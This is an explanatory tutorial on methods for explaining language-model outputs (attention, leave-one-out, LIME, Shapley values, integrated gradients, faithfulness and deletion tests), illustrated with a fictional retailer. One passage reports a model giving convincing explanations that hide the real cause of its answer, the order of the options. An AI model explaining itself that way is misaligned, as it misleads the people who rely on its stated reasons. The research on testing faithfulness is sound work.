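# Explaining the outputs of sentiment, translation and chatbot models, and the limits of the reasons they give

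## What an explanation of a language model's output has to show

A language model is a program that computes probabilities over text, which it can use to label a message, translate a sentence or answer a question. The computation involves millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why the model produced a particular output just by reading them. The field that tries to recover these reasons is called interpretability or explainability, and much of the literature on language uses the two terms interchangeably.

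Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, define explaining as extracting an insight into some mechanism of the system and communicating it to the people concerned in terms they understand. An explanation therefore fails if it is correct but reaches a customer as an unreadable table of scores, or if it is clear but describes a mechanism that played no part in the output.

Larkfield is a fictional retailer that sells kitchen goods online in several countries. Its messages and figures are also fictional. It uses three language systems. A classifier labels each incoming message positive or negative, so that unhappy customers reach a person sooner. A translator turns German messages into English for the support staff and turns their replies back into German. A chatbot answers questions from documents such as the returns policy and drafts text such as apologies and product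 descriptions. Larkfield hosts the classifier and the translator on its own machines. It rents the chatbot from a supplier and uses it through an interface that accepts and returns text.

A customer writes, "The kettle came quickly, but the lid does not close." The classifier labels the message negative, and someone at Larkfield asks why.

### From text to numbers

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises these lists layer by layer so that each one also reflects the surrounding text. These intermediate numbers are called the model's activations.

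Attention moves information between positions. To revise the numbers for "close", the model takes a weighted average of information from other positions, perhaps with a large weight on "not". Earlier work found that these weights do not consistently match the importance of the words, although people often read them as an explanation because they seem to show which words mattered. For this reason, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, a comparative study from 2026, describes attention as a visual aid rather than a definitive explanation.

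In the last step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the logit for a token y as ℓ(y) = h · W(y), where h is the list of activations at the current position and W(y) is a list of learned numbers for that token. Exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials gives the next-token probabilities.

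Larkfield's classifier works the same way with only two possible outputs. Suppose it gives the kettle message a probability of 0.90 for negative. The log-odds are ln(0.90 / 0.10), or about 2.2, which equals the logit for negative minus the logit for positive. If an engineer deletes "not" and the probability of negative drops to 0.30, the log-odds fall to about −0.8, a change of about 3.0. Explanation methods often work in log-odds because probabilities compress differences near zero and one. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the probability of the other label and adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04.

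The translator and the chatbot produce sequences of tokens. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the system picks one and appends it to the input, and the model computes again. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the input and all the tokens before it. The reason for a word can therefore lie partly in the earlier words of the output. If a German reply about the lid already contains the masculine article "der", the noun "Deckel" becomes more likely than the feminine "Klappe", whatever the English source contributed.

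What needs explaining is also less obvious when a model generates text. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's open-source toolkit for explaining generated text, contrasts two approaches. The widely used SHAP library treats generation as a series of classification problems and gives every input token a separate score for every output token, so the user gets a large grid of numbers. The IBM toolkit instead reduces a whole phrase or sentence of output to one number. This can be the log-probability of the original output given a changed input, when probabilities are available, or a measure of similarity between the original and new outputs, when the model returns only text.

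### Correct, convincing or faithful

When a manager at Larkfield asks whether an explanation is any good, she may doubt the label, find the explanation unconvincing, or want to know what produced the label. Evidence that resolves one of these concerns usually doesn't resolve the others.

An explanation can be good even when the output it explains is wrong. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a paper on software for comparing explanation methods, uses the film review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", which the model XLM-RoBERTa-base misclassified. A scoring method can still rank the review's words by their effect on the wrong label. If it ranked "masterpiece" highest, and that word did lead the model to the label, the ranking would be a good explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against judging explanations by human-provided correct labels,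 because these bring in people's views of what the model should have done.

The same paper distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction most later work relies on. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

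*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reproduces a case in which a model's explanations sound convincing but aren't faithful to how it reached its answers. The prompt is a question about whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with (A) for implausible and (B) for plausible. The model's output is (B), with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football and a skilful player could well take one. When the two options are swapped, the output is again (B), which now means implausible, with the explanation that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw it alone, but only the order of the options changed, and neither explanation mentions it.

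A single pair of outputs is weak evidence, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests of faithfulness have to allow for this variation. Anyone repeating the example would want to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

Even together, an accurate prediction and a plausible explanation do not show that the explanation is faithful. Wang (2026) makes this argument in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* about using language models to explain people's decisions, but it also applies to explanations of a language model's outputs. If an accurate predictor were connected to a second system that saw only its predictions and wrote persuasive explanations for them, the pair would pass tests of both accuracy and plausibility, even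 though the second system would have no information about how the predictor works.

### How a claim of faithfulness can fail

It is hard to test directly whether an explanation shows "the process by which the model arrived at its output". Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition of this requirement in the literature, only three working assumptions: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues think all three fit current language models poorly. Outputs vary between runs, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed from the text.

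A causal reading is more useful because it turns an explanation into a prediction about an experiment. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful when it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of changing the model or its input. Suppose an attribution assigns "not" 3.0 of the log-odds for negative in the kettle message. Deleting the word should then lower the log-odds by about 3.0, and a measured drop of 0.4 would refute the attribution.

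Their other condition is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for the altered input. A sentence with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the missing word mattered. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company whose own model is built to satisfy this definition, so there is reason for some caution about their conclusion that explanations added after training cannot guarantee it. The agreement condition is still useful for any model.

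A check must also be able to show that an explanation is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a simple example, which is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it wasn't about what the model had learned.

Passing such checks is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves out information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, and ask instead for methods that are faithful enough for a given task or set of inputs. For Larkfield, a method might be good enough on short complaints but useless on sarcastic ones.

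### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test in which a person is given an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the classifier would label the "masterpiece" review positive, the right answer is "positive".

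Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both this forward test and a counterfactual test. In the counterfactual test, people see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited input. For example, a support agent who learns that "not" drove the label on the kettle message should be able to predict the label for "the lid does close". The participants were 32 trained undergraduates, who gave over 2,100 responses on film reviews and tables of personal data. On the reviews, they predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time before seeing explanations, and none of the five explanation methods raised that figure by a statistically significant amount. The largest average gain was 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants' ratings of the explanations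 did not predict which ones helped them, which is a good reason not to replace such tests with a satisfaction survey.

The comparison with a baseline is essential, and the usual measure is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it. Researchers now often replace the human observer with a second language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that this second model can score above 70% on several datasets from the task description and label names alone. The researchers had balanced the test so that the model under study was wrong half the time, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. The second model was therefore sharing many of the first model's mistakes without any information about it. Adding explanations improved the score little. When the researchers hid the label names to block this shortcut, the best-scoring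 "explanation" merely named the predicted class.

The relationship between simulatability and faithfulness depends partly on how they are defined. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a human or a language model. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept predicting the model's decisions as a test of faithfulness, but not whether an explanation helps users do their own work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do their jobs better, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its output. A correct prediction of the output can also rest on a clue like this, so simulatability is better evidence that an explanation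 is useful than that it identifies the cause of the output.

### Access to the model, and who is asking

How much Larkfield can learn about a model's output depends on its access to the model. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that return only text, systems that also return the probabilities of output tokens, and models whose internals are open. An engineer who has the weights can read the attention weights, inspect and alter the activations, and compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input number changes slightly. Larkfield has this access to its classifier and translator, but gets only text from the chatbot.

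An explanation should not depend on getting probabilities from a supplier. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". This is a user's report, not official documentation, but another developer on the same forum describes a related problem. With reasoning switched off, the developer received log-probabilities for classification labels as normal, but they came back empty once the developer required the output to follow a fixed format.

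More access to a model does not always give a better explanation. *Pando* (2026) compares methods that use a model's internals with asking the model to explain itself. An agent that received only the model's explanations reached 81.8% accuracy on held-out cases when they were faithful and 73.1% when they were not, compared with 75.0% for a baseline without internal access. When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient-based attribution consistently improved accuracy, while the other internal methods stayed within about one percentage point of the baseline. Asking the model is easy and works well when its explanations are faithful, but someone who has only the text cannot tell from a single answer whether they are.

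What an explanation has to show also depends on who is asking. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts audiences by what they know and what they need to do. Larkfield's engineer wants to find and repair faults and can use scores or internal features. The support agent knows the products and the customers but not the model, and has about a minute to decide whether to act on a label. The customer wants to understand a decision or contest it. An auditor checks for fairness and compliance, so she needs to see patterns across many messages. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for agents, customers and auditors, and tracing internal components only for developers. These pairings are proposals, not results of user trials.

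Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort some 2,000 papers on interpretability. They found that people who do not build language systems take less interest in internal components, and that nearly half of the papers from fields outside natural language processing use explanations in natural language. Such explanations suit customers best, but they also most need checking for faithfulness, because a language model produces fluent text whether or not that text describes the cause of its output.

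| Question | Access | Method | Who is likely to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words moved the label or the translation? | Weights, or output probabilities | Attribution by gradients, or by ablation of words | Engineer, auditor |
| What change to the message would have changed the output? | Text only | Counterfactuals | Support agent, customer, auditor |
| Which document or instruction shaped the answer? | Output probabilities; text only, less precisely | Ablation of passages, then comparison of outputs | Engineer, support agent |
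| Which internal features took part? | Weights and activations | Ablation or alteration of internal features | Engineer |
| What reason does the model give? | Text only | Self-explanation or written reasoning, with a separate test of faithfulness | Support agent, customer |
| Does the explanation help anyone predict the model? | Text only, plus new inputs | Simulatability test against a baseline without explanations | Auditor, engineer |

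## Finding which words decided a sentiment label

An engineer at Larkfield can change a message and rerun the sentiment classifier as often as she likes. The simplest way to find the words behind a label is to delete each word in turn and see how the output changes. Most other scoring methods are variations on this experiment, and they can give different results even for a two-word message.

Suppose a customer's whole review is "not good". The engineer runs the classifier on every version of the review and records the log-odds of a positive label. These figures are made up, like all the scores for Larkfield's messages below.

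| Text | Log-odds of positive | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | 0.50 |
| "good" | +2.0 | 0.88 |
| "not" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a word by subtracting the output without that word from the output for the full message. The full message has log-odds of −1.5. Without "not", the log-odds are +2.0, so "not" scores −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5. Without "good", they are −0.5, so "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0.

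A negative score for "good" accurately reflects the experiment, because the classifier leans further towards negative when "good" follows "not" than when "not" stands alone. The scores add up to −4.5, while the whole message changed the log-odds by only −1.5, so they aren't shares of a total.

A message of M words takes M + 1 runs of the model, or eleven for the ten-word kettle message, and the engineer needs only the output probability. The main weakness is redundancy. If a customer writes "broken and useless" and either adjective is enough for a negative label, deleting one changes little, and both can score near zero. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of probability helps when the remaining word doesn't fully replace the deleted one. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two warning signs,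 where deleting one might cut the log-odds of the predicted label from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that deletes several words at once. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, works as follows:

1. Generate many versions of the message, each with a random selection of words missing.
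2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Give each version a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original message and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, with the closer versions counting for more. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable.

The coefficients of the linear model are the word scores. For "not good" there are only four versions to fit, and the scores depend heavily on how those versions are weighted. If the empty version has almost no weight, the fit gives the leave-one-out scores, −3.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good". With equal weights, it gives −2.0 and +0.5. With weights of 1 for the full message, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, it gives −2.9 and −0.4. The choice of weights, which few readers of the explanation will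 see, therefore decides whether "good" counts for or against a positive label.

With those last weights, the linear model also predicts −1.3 for the full message, while the classifier's real output is −1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the message, and they suggest reporting how well the fit matches the sampled outputs. Random sampling is also a problem, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's own fitting procedure. Delaunay compared LIME's rankings from 128 and 1,024 samples of the same texts and found a correlation of only about 0.6. Using 512 samples instead of 128 raised it to nearly 0.8, although this check covered just ten texts.

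LIME needs access only to the model's outputs, and its running time is the number of samples multiplied by the time for one run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees and around ten minutes for a large image network.

Even an approximate explanation can expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

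### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the change in the classifier's output. Imagine building the message from nothing by adding its words in a random order, and noting how much the output changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

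φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of words that leaves out word i, |S| is the number of words in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those words are present. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" comes first, it changes the log-odds by +2.0, and "not" then lowers them from +2.0 to −1.5, a change of −3.5. If "not" comes first, it changes the log-odds by −0.5, and "good" then lowers them from −0.5 to −1.5, a change of −1.0. Averaged over both orders, "not" contributes (−3.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −2.0 and "good" contributes (2.0 − 1.0) / 2 = +0.5. These sum to −1.5, the difference in log-odds between the full message and the empty text.

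Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped LIME, Shapley values and several other methods into one family, whose explanations are sums of one score per input feature. They proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions within this family. The scores and the baseline output must add up to the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. LIME's usual weights break the first or the third condition, as the −1.3 above did.

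The proof takes v(S) as given, but its value depends on how we handle the missing words. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by setting v(S) to the model's average output over inputs that share the words in S. For text, engineers usually delete the missing words or replace them with a placeholder, and this choice can change the scores.

Calculating the scores exactly requires running the model on every subset of words, which takes 1,024 runs for the kettle message and over a million for a message of twenty words. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, samples subsets and fits a linear model as LIME does, but weights the subsets differently. For a message of M words, a subset of k words gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full message, which forces the scores to add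 up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two texts. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs.

### Why the two methods disagree about "good"

If the two words acted independently, "not good" would have log-odds of 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5. The classifier's output is −1.5, so the interaction between the words contributes −3.0. Leave-one-out assigns the whole −3.0 to each word, because deleting either one removes the interaction. "Good" gets 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, and "not" gets −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5. Shapley values split the −3.0 equally, so "good" gets 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0.

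Leave-one-out is the right score for a support agent who wants to know what the classifier would have done if the customer had left a word out. Shapley values suit an auditor who wants to divide each message's total effect among its words and compare the shares across thousands of messages. Deleting "good" makes the output less negative, so someone who reads its Shapley score of +0.5 as a prediction about deletion will get the direction wrong. The score would therefore be unfaithful under Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition if the test were deleting one word from the full message.

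### Integrated gradients

An engineer who has the model's weights can compute gradients with little computation, but a gradient can miss an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving the input from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1.

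Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of information, to the real input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output and α is the fraction of the path covered. The engineer adds up the scores for each token's list of numbers to get one score per token. These token scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

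To apply this to "not good", the engineer needs to know the classifier's log-odds between the four texts in the table. Let g and n measure how far "good" and "not" have moved from the baseline, from 0 to 1, and suppose the log-odds are 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, which fits all four values. On the straight path both words move together, so g = n = α. The slope for "good" is 2 − 3α, which starts at +2.0, ends at −1.0 and averages +0.5. The slope for "not" averages −2.0. These averages match the Shapley values, while the gradients at the end of the path, −1.0 for "good" and −3.5 for "not", match leave-one-out.

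Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for some functions but not others. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input with value 1, because that input determines the minimum all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

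The scores depend on the baseline as much as on the path. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing each word's numbers with zeros and checking that the model's output for this baseline is close to zero. Suppose the classifier gave the baseline log-odds of +1.0. The scores for "not good" would then have to add up to −2.5, and they would partly reflect the classifier's output for the zeros. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes the choice of baseline as an open research question. The intermediate points are also artificial, since halving each of the numbers for "good" gives a list that doesn't represent any word.

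Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves four replacements, each from a different set of conditions. The new proofs make the method's mathematical basis more secure, but an engineer still has to choose a baseline.

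A sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and each point needs one gradient calculation. The number of calculations doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the message, so integrated gradients is attractive for long texts, but it requires the model's weights.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights need no extra computation, because the model already produces them, and they are easy to display as highlights on the text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that people should not treat them as reasons. Their firm conclusions are about an older type of model, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and then takes a single attention-weighted average before choosing a label.

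*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes the two experiments behind Jain and Wallace's argument that attention weights cannot faithfully explain a label. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient scores and leave-one-out scores. The gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed well with each other but correlated only weakly with attention. They then replaced the attention weights in trained models, first by shuffling them and then by searching for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights easily. They reasoned that if a model would give the same label with its attention on different words, the original weights cannot faithfully explain that label.

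Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first experiment convincing but not the second. In the second, Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the part of the model that computes them and searched for new weights for each text separately. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so many different weightings can produce the same result. Finding such weightings doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

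They ran four experiments of their own. In one, they forced the attention weights to be equal for all words and retrained the model. On film reviews, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, and on two sets of news articles it hardly changed. Where a model works just as well without learned attention, its attention weights can't explain much. In another, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between runs. Attention was stable on short film reviews but varied widely on part of a set of medical records, so a large difference between two sets of weights is less surprising for those records.

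In the third experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the original model's attention weights and used them in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the frozen ones. In the fourth experiment, they trained a complete model to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This was possible, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's search. With these new weights, the simpler model's score on film reviews fell to 0.700. But on one of the two medical tasks, they worked as well as the originals.

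Together these results suggest that learned attention often carries information about which words are useful but doesn't reliably rank them by their effect on the output. Later work supports this reading. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith deleted words to see how soon the label changed, and found that attention combined with its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention a better explanation, and cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why people should try when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

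Attention weights are harder to interpret in current models, which have many layers with several sets of weights in each. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a word they were otherwise very likely to use. The average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model used the word. An attention weight alone doesn't show what the model did with the information. A highlighted word is a reasonable candidate to delete next, to see whether the prediction changes. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation, then runs this test on the most-attended sentences of a legal case.

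### Negation, sarcasm and other combinations

A list with one score per word cannot show the −3.0 that "not" and "good" contribute together. Sarcasm causes the same problem. Suppose a customer writes "Great, it leaks", and the classifier gives log-odds of positive of +2.0 for "great" alone, −1.0 for "it leaks" alone and −3.0 for the whole message. Treating "it leaks" as one unit, the Shapley value of "great" is (2.0 − 2.0) / 2 = 0. A word that the classifier ignored would also score 0, but "great" raises the log-odds by 2.0 on its own and lowers them by 2.0 when added to "it leaks". Leave-one-out gives "great" a score of −2.0, which shows that the word makes a positive label less likely in this message, but not that it would make one more likely elsewhere.

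Single scores can also hide whether the classifier needed both of two words or just one. Suppose "broken" and "useless" together raise the log-odds of negative by 4.0. Each word has a Shapley value of 2.0 whether either word is enough on its own or the classifier needs both. Leave-one-out separates these cases, giving each word a score of 0 in the first and 4.0 in the second, but a reader who sees two zeros may conclude that neither word mattered.

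Delaunay tested this by planting rules in a model's instructions. One rule was to mark a routine medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words, such as "velvet" and "cobalt". When a note contained both and one was deleted, the probability of "urgent" stayed between 0.97 and 0.999. Across 28 cases, code words made up 71% of the two top-ranked words under leave-one-out, 89% under LIME and 100% under Kernel SHAP. When the rule required both code words, leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP each found them every time.

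An engineer can measure the interaction between two words by calculating v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). This gives −3.0 for "not good". For "broken" and "useless" it gives −4.0 if either word is enough and +4.0 if the classifier needs both. Delaunay averaged this quantity over different contexts and, using log-odds, correctly identified all 28 either-word rules. The same calculation on probabilities identified 82% of them, because probabilities barely change near 1. For rules that required both words, probabilities did slightly better than log-odds. Even the kettle message has 45 pairs of words, so Delaunay calculated interactions only among the highest-scoring words. For negation, scoring a phrase such as "not good" as one unit takes less computation.

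### When the classifier is a prompted language model

If Larkfield replaced its classifier with a rented language model instructed to label each message, the engineer could no longer use integrated gradients or attention weights. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP would still work, as long as they kept the instruction fixed and changed only the customer's words.

These methods are easiest to use when the interface returns the probability of each label. Delaunay timed Kernel SHAP explanations with 512 queries on a single local graphics card. They took about 15 seconds when an eight-billion-parameter model returned the probabilities for a one-token label, and between 4 and 41 minutes when it had to write structured output or reasoning first. Explanations were fastest, at 1.3 to 3.2 seconds, for decision models, a type that TypeSafe AI introduced with its model Jev in September 2026. These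 models return a probability for each option on a fixed list and write no text. Delaunay tested them on logical inference, medical triage and malicious prompts, so their performance on customer sentiment is unknown.

The same audit found that a field labelled "confidence" in these interfaces did not contain the probability of the chosen label. In one case, the top probability was 0.896 and the reported confidence was 0.632. The audit also found that adding a second question to a request changed 11.7% of the smallest model's yes-or-no answers, but only 0.1% for a larger model in the same family. An engineer scoring words should therefore use the label probabilities and ask one question per request.

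If the interface returns only a label, leave-one-out shows only whether deleting a word changes that label. For "not good", deleting "not" changes the label to positive, but deleting "good" leaves it negative, so "good" appears to have no effect. When the model's answers vary between runs, the engineer can repeat each version and count the labels. Twenty repeats of the kettle message and its ten deletions take 220 calls, and twenty repeats of 512 versions take 10,240. With twenty repeats, a proportion near one half still has a standard error of about 0.11, so small effects can't be distinguished from random variation. For a prompted model that returns only labels, she will usually learn more from a few chosen deletions, each repeated many times, than from a full set of word scores.

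## Testing whether the highlighted words are the right ones

A scoring method always returns a top-ranked word, even when its scores describe the classifier badly. An engineer can test whether the top-ranked words affected the label by deleting them, or deleting everything else, and running the classifier again.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two experiments into standard measures. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

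comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because the model's confidence drops when they are removed. They also have low sufficiency, because the model keeps most of its confidence when given only those words. The name "sufficiency" is awkward, since a low score means that the words are sufficient.

The invented classifier gives "not good" a 0.818 probability of being negative. If the highlighted word is "not", deleting it leaves "good", which has a probability of 0.119, so comprehensiveness is 0.698. Keeping only "not" gives 0.622, so sufficiency is 0.195. If "good" is highlighted instead, comprehensiveness is 0.195 and sufficiency is 0.698, so "not" is the better highlight by both measures.

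The numbers swap because keeping only some words is the same as deleting all the others. The sufficiency of the highlighted words therefore always equals the comprehensiveness of the unhighlighted words.

Both measures depend on how much text a method highlights. Highlighting a whole message always gives a sufficiency of zero, so a comparison is fair only if every method highlights the same number of words. DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the ten-word kettle message, those percentages round up to one, one, one, two and five words. Delaunay counts such repeats only once.

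A deletion curve removes the words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the probability of the original label after each step. For "not good", removing "not" first gives probabilities of 0.818 for the full text, 0.119 for "good" and 0.500 for the empty text. The area under this curve is 0.39 when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. Removing "good" first gives an area of 0.64. A smaller area means that the words at the top of the ranking mattered more. An insertion curve adds words to an empty text in the same order, and a larger area is better.

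These tests check only the ranking. Leave-one-out and Shapley values both put "not" first, so they get identical results, even though one method scores "good" as pushing the label towards negative and the other scores it as pushing the label away. To test the sizes of the scores, the engineer needs a measure such as infidelity, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses alongside deletion. Infidelity is zero when the scores perfectly predict the effects of the chosen changes to the input. If those changes are single deletions, leave-one-out has zero infidelity by construction, but the Shapley values for "not good" do not.

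### How large a score has to be

A comprehensiveness of 0.19 is hard to interpret without the score for deleting random words. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for simple gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. On reports of medical trials, where the model performed poorly, the scores were 0.006, 0.046, −0.002 and −0.001, in the same order. Deleting words can hardly distinguish good rankings from bad ones when the model extracts little from the text.

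Delaunay ran a larger set of tests on the smallest of the decision models, which has 0.8 billion parameters. The 100 texts were sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and artificial medical notes, where it chooses a level of urgency. The table gives the deletion results for questions with three options.

| Texts | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) |
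|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 |
| | LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 |
| | Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Medical notes | Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| | LIME | 0.464 | −0.022 | 0.152 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.453 | −0.065 | 0.122 |
| | Random | 0.056 | 0.393 | 0.561 |

All three methods easily beat the random ranking. LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only slightly, and which one does better depends on the measure, so these results are a poor reason to choose one over the other. Leave-one-out does worse on most of these measures, which fits its known weakness with redundant words. This is one audit by one researcher, on a type of model that Larkfield doesn't use. The random baseline should still matter on the engineer's own classifier, but the exact order of the methods may be different.

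### What sufficiency leaves open

The negative values in the table mean that the model was more confident with only the top-ranked words than with the whole note. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives a similar case from a film review. The model assigned a higher probability of positive sentiment to the words "the greatest family-oriented" than to the full text, because the other words lowered it.

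Kamp and colleagues tested whether a low sufficiency score shows that the highlighted words are informative. They trained four models, each with 110 to 160 million parameters, on six datasets with human-annotated highlights. They expected the models to do best on texts with low scores, where the marked words alone seemed enough to predict the label, but found the opposite in most comparisons. For each model, they examined a version also trained to attend to the marked words, on the task where this training helped most. BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

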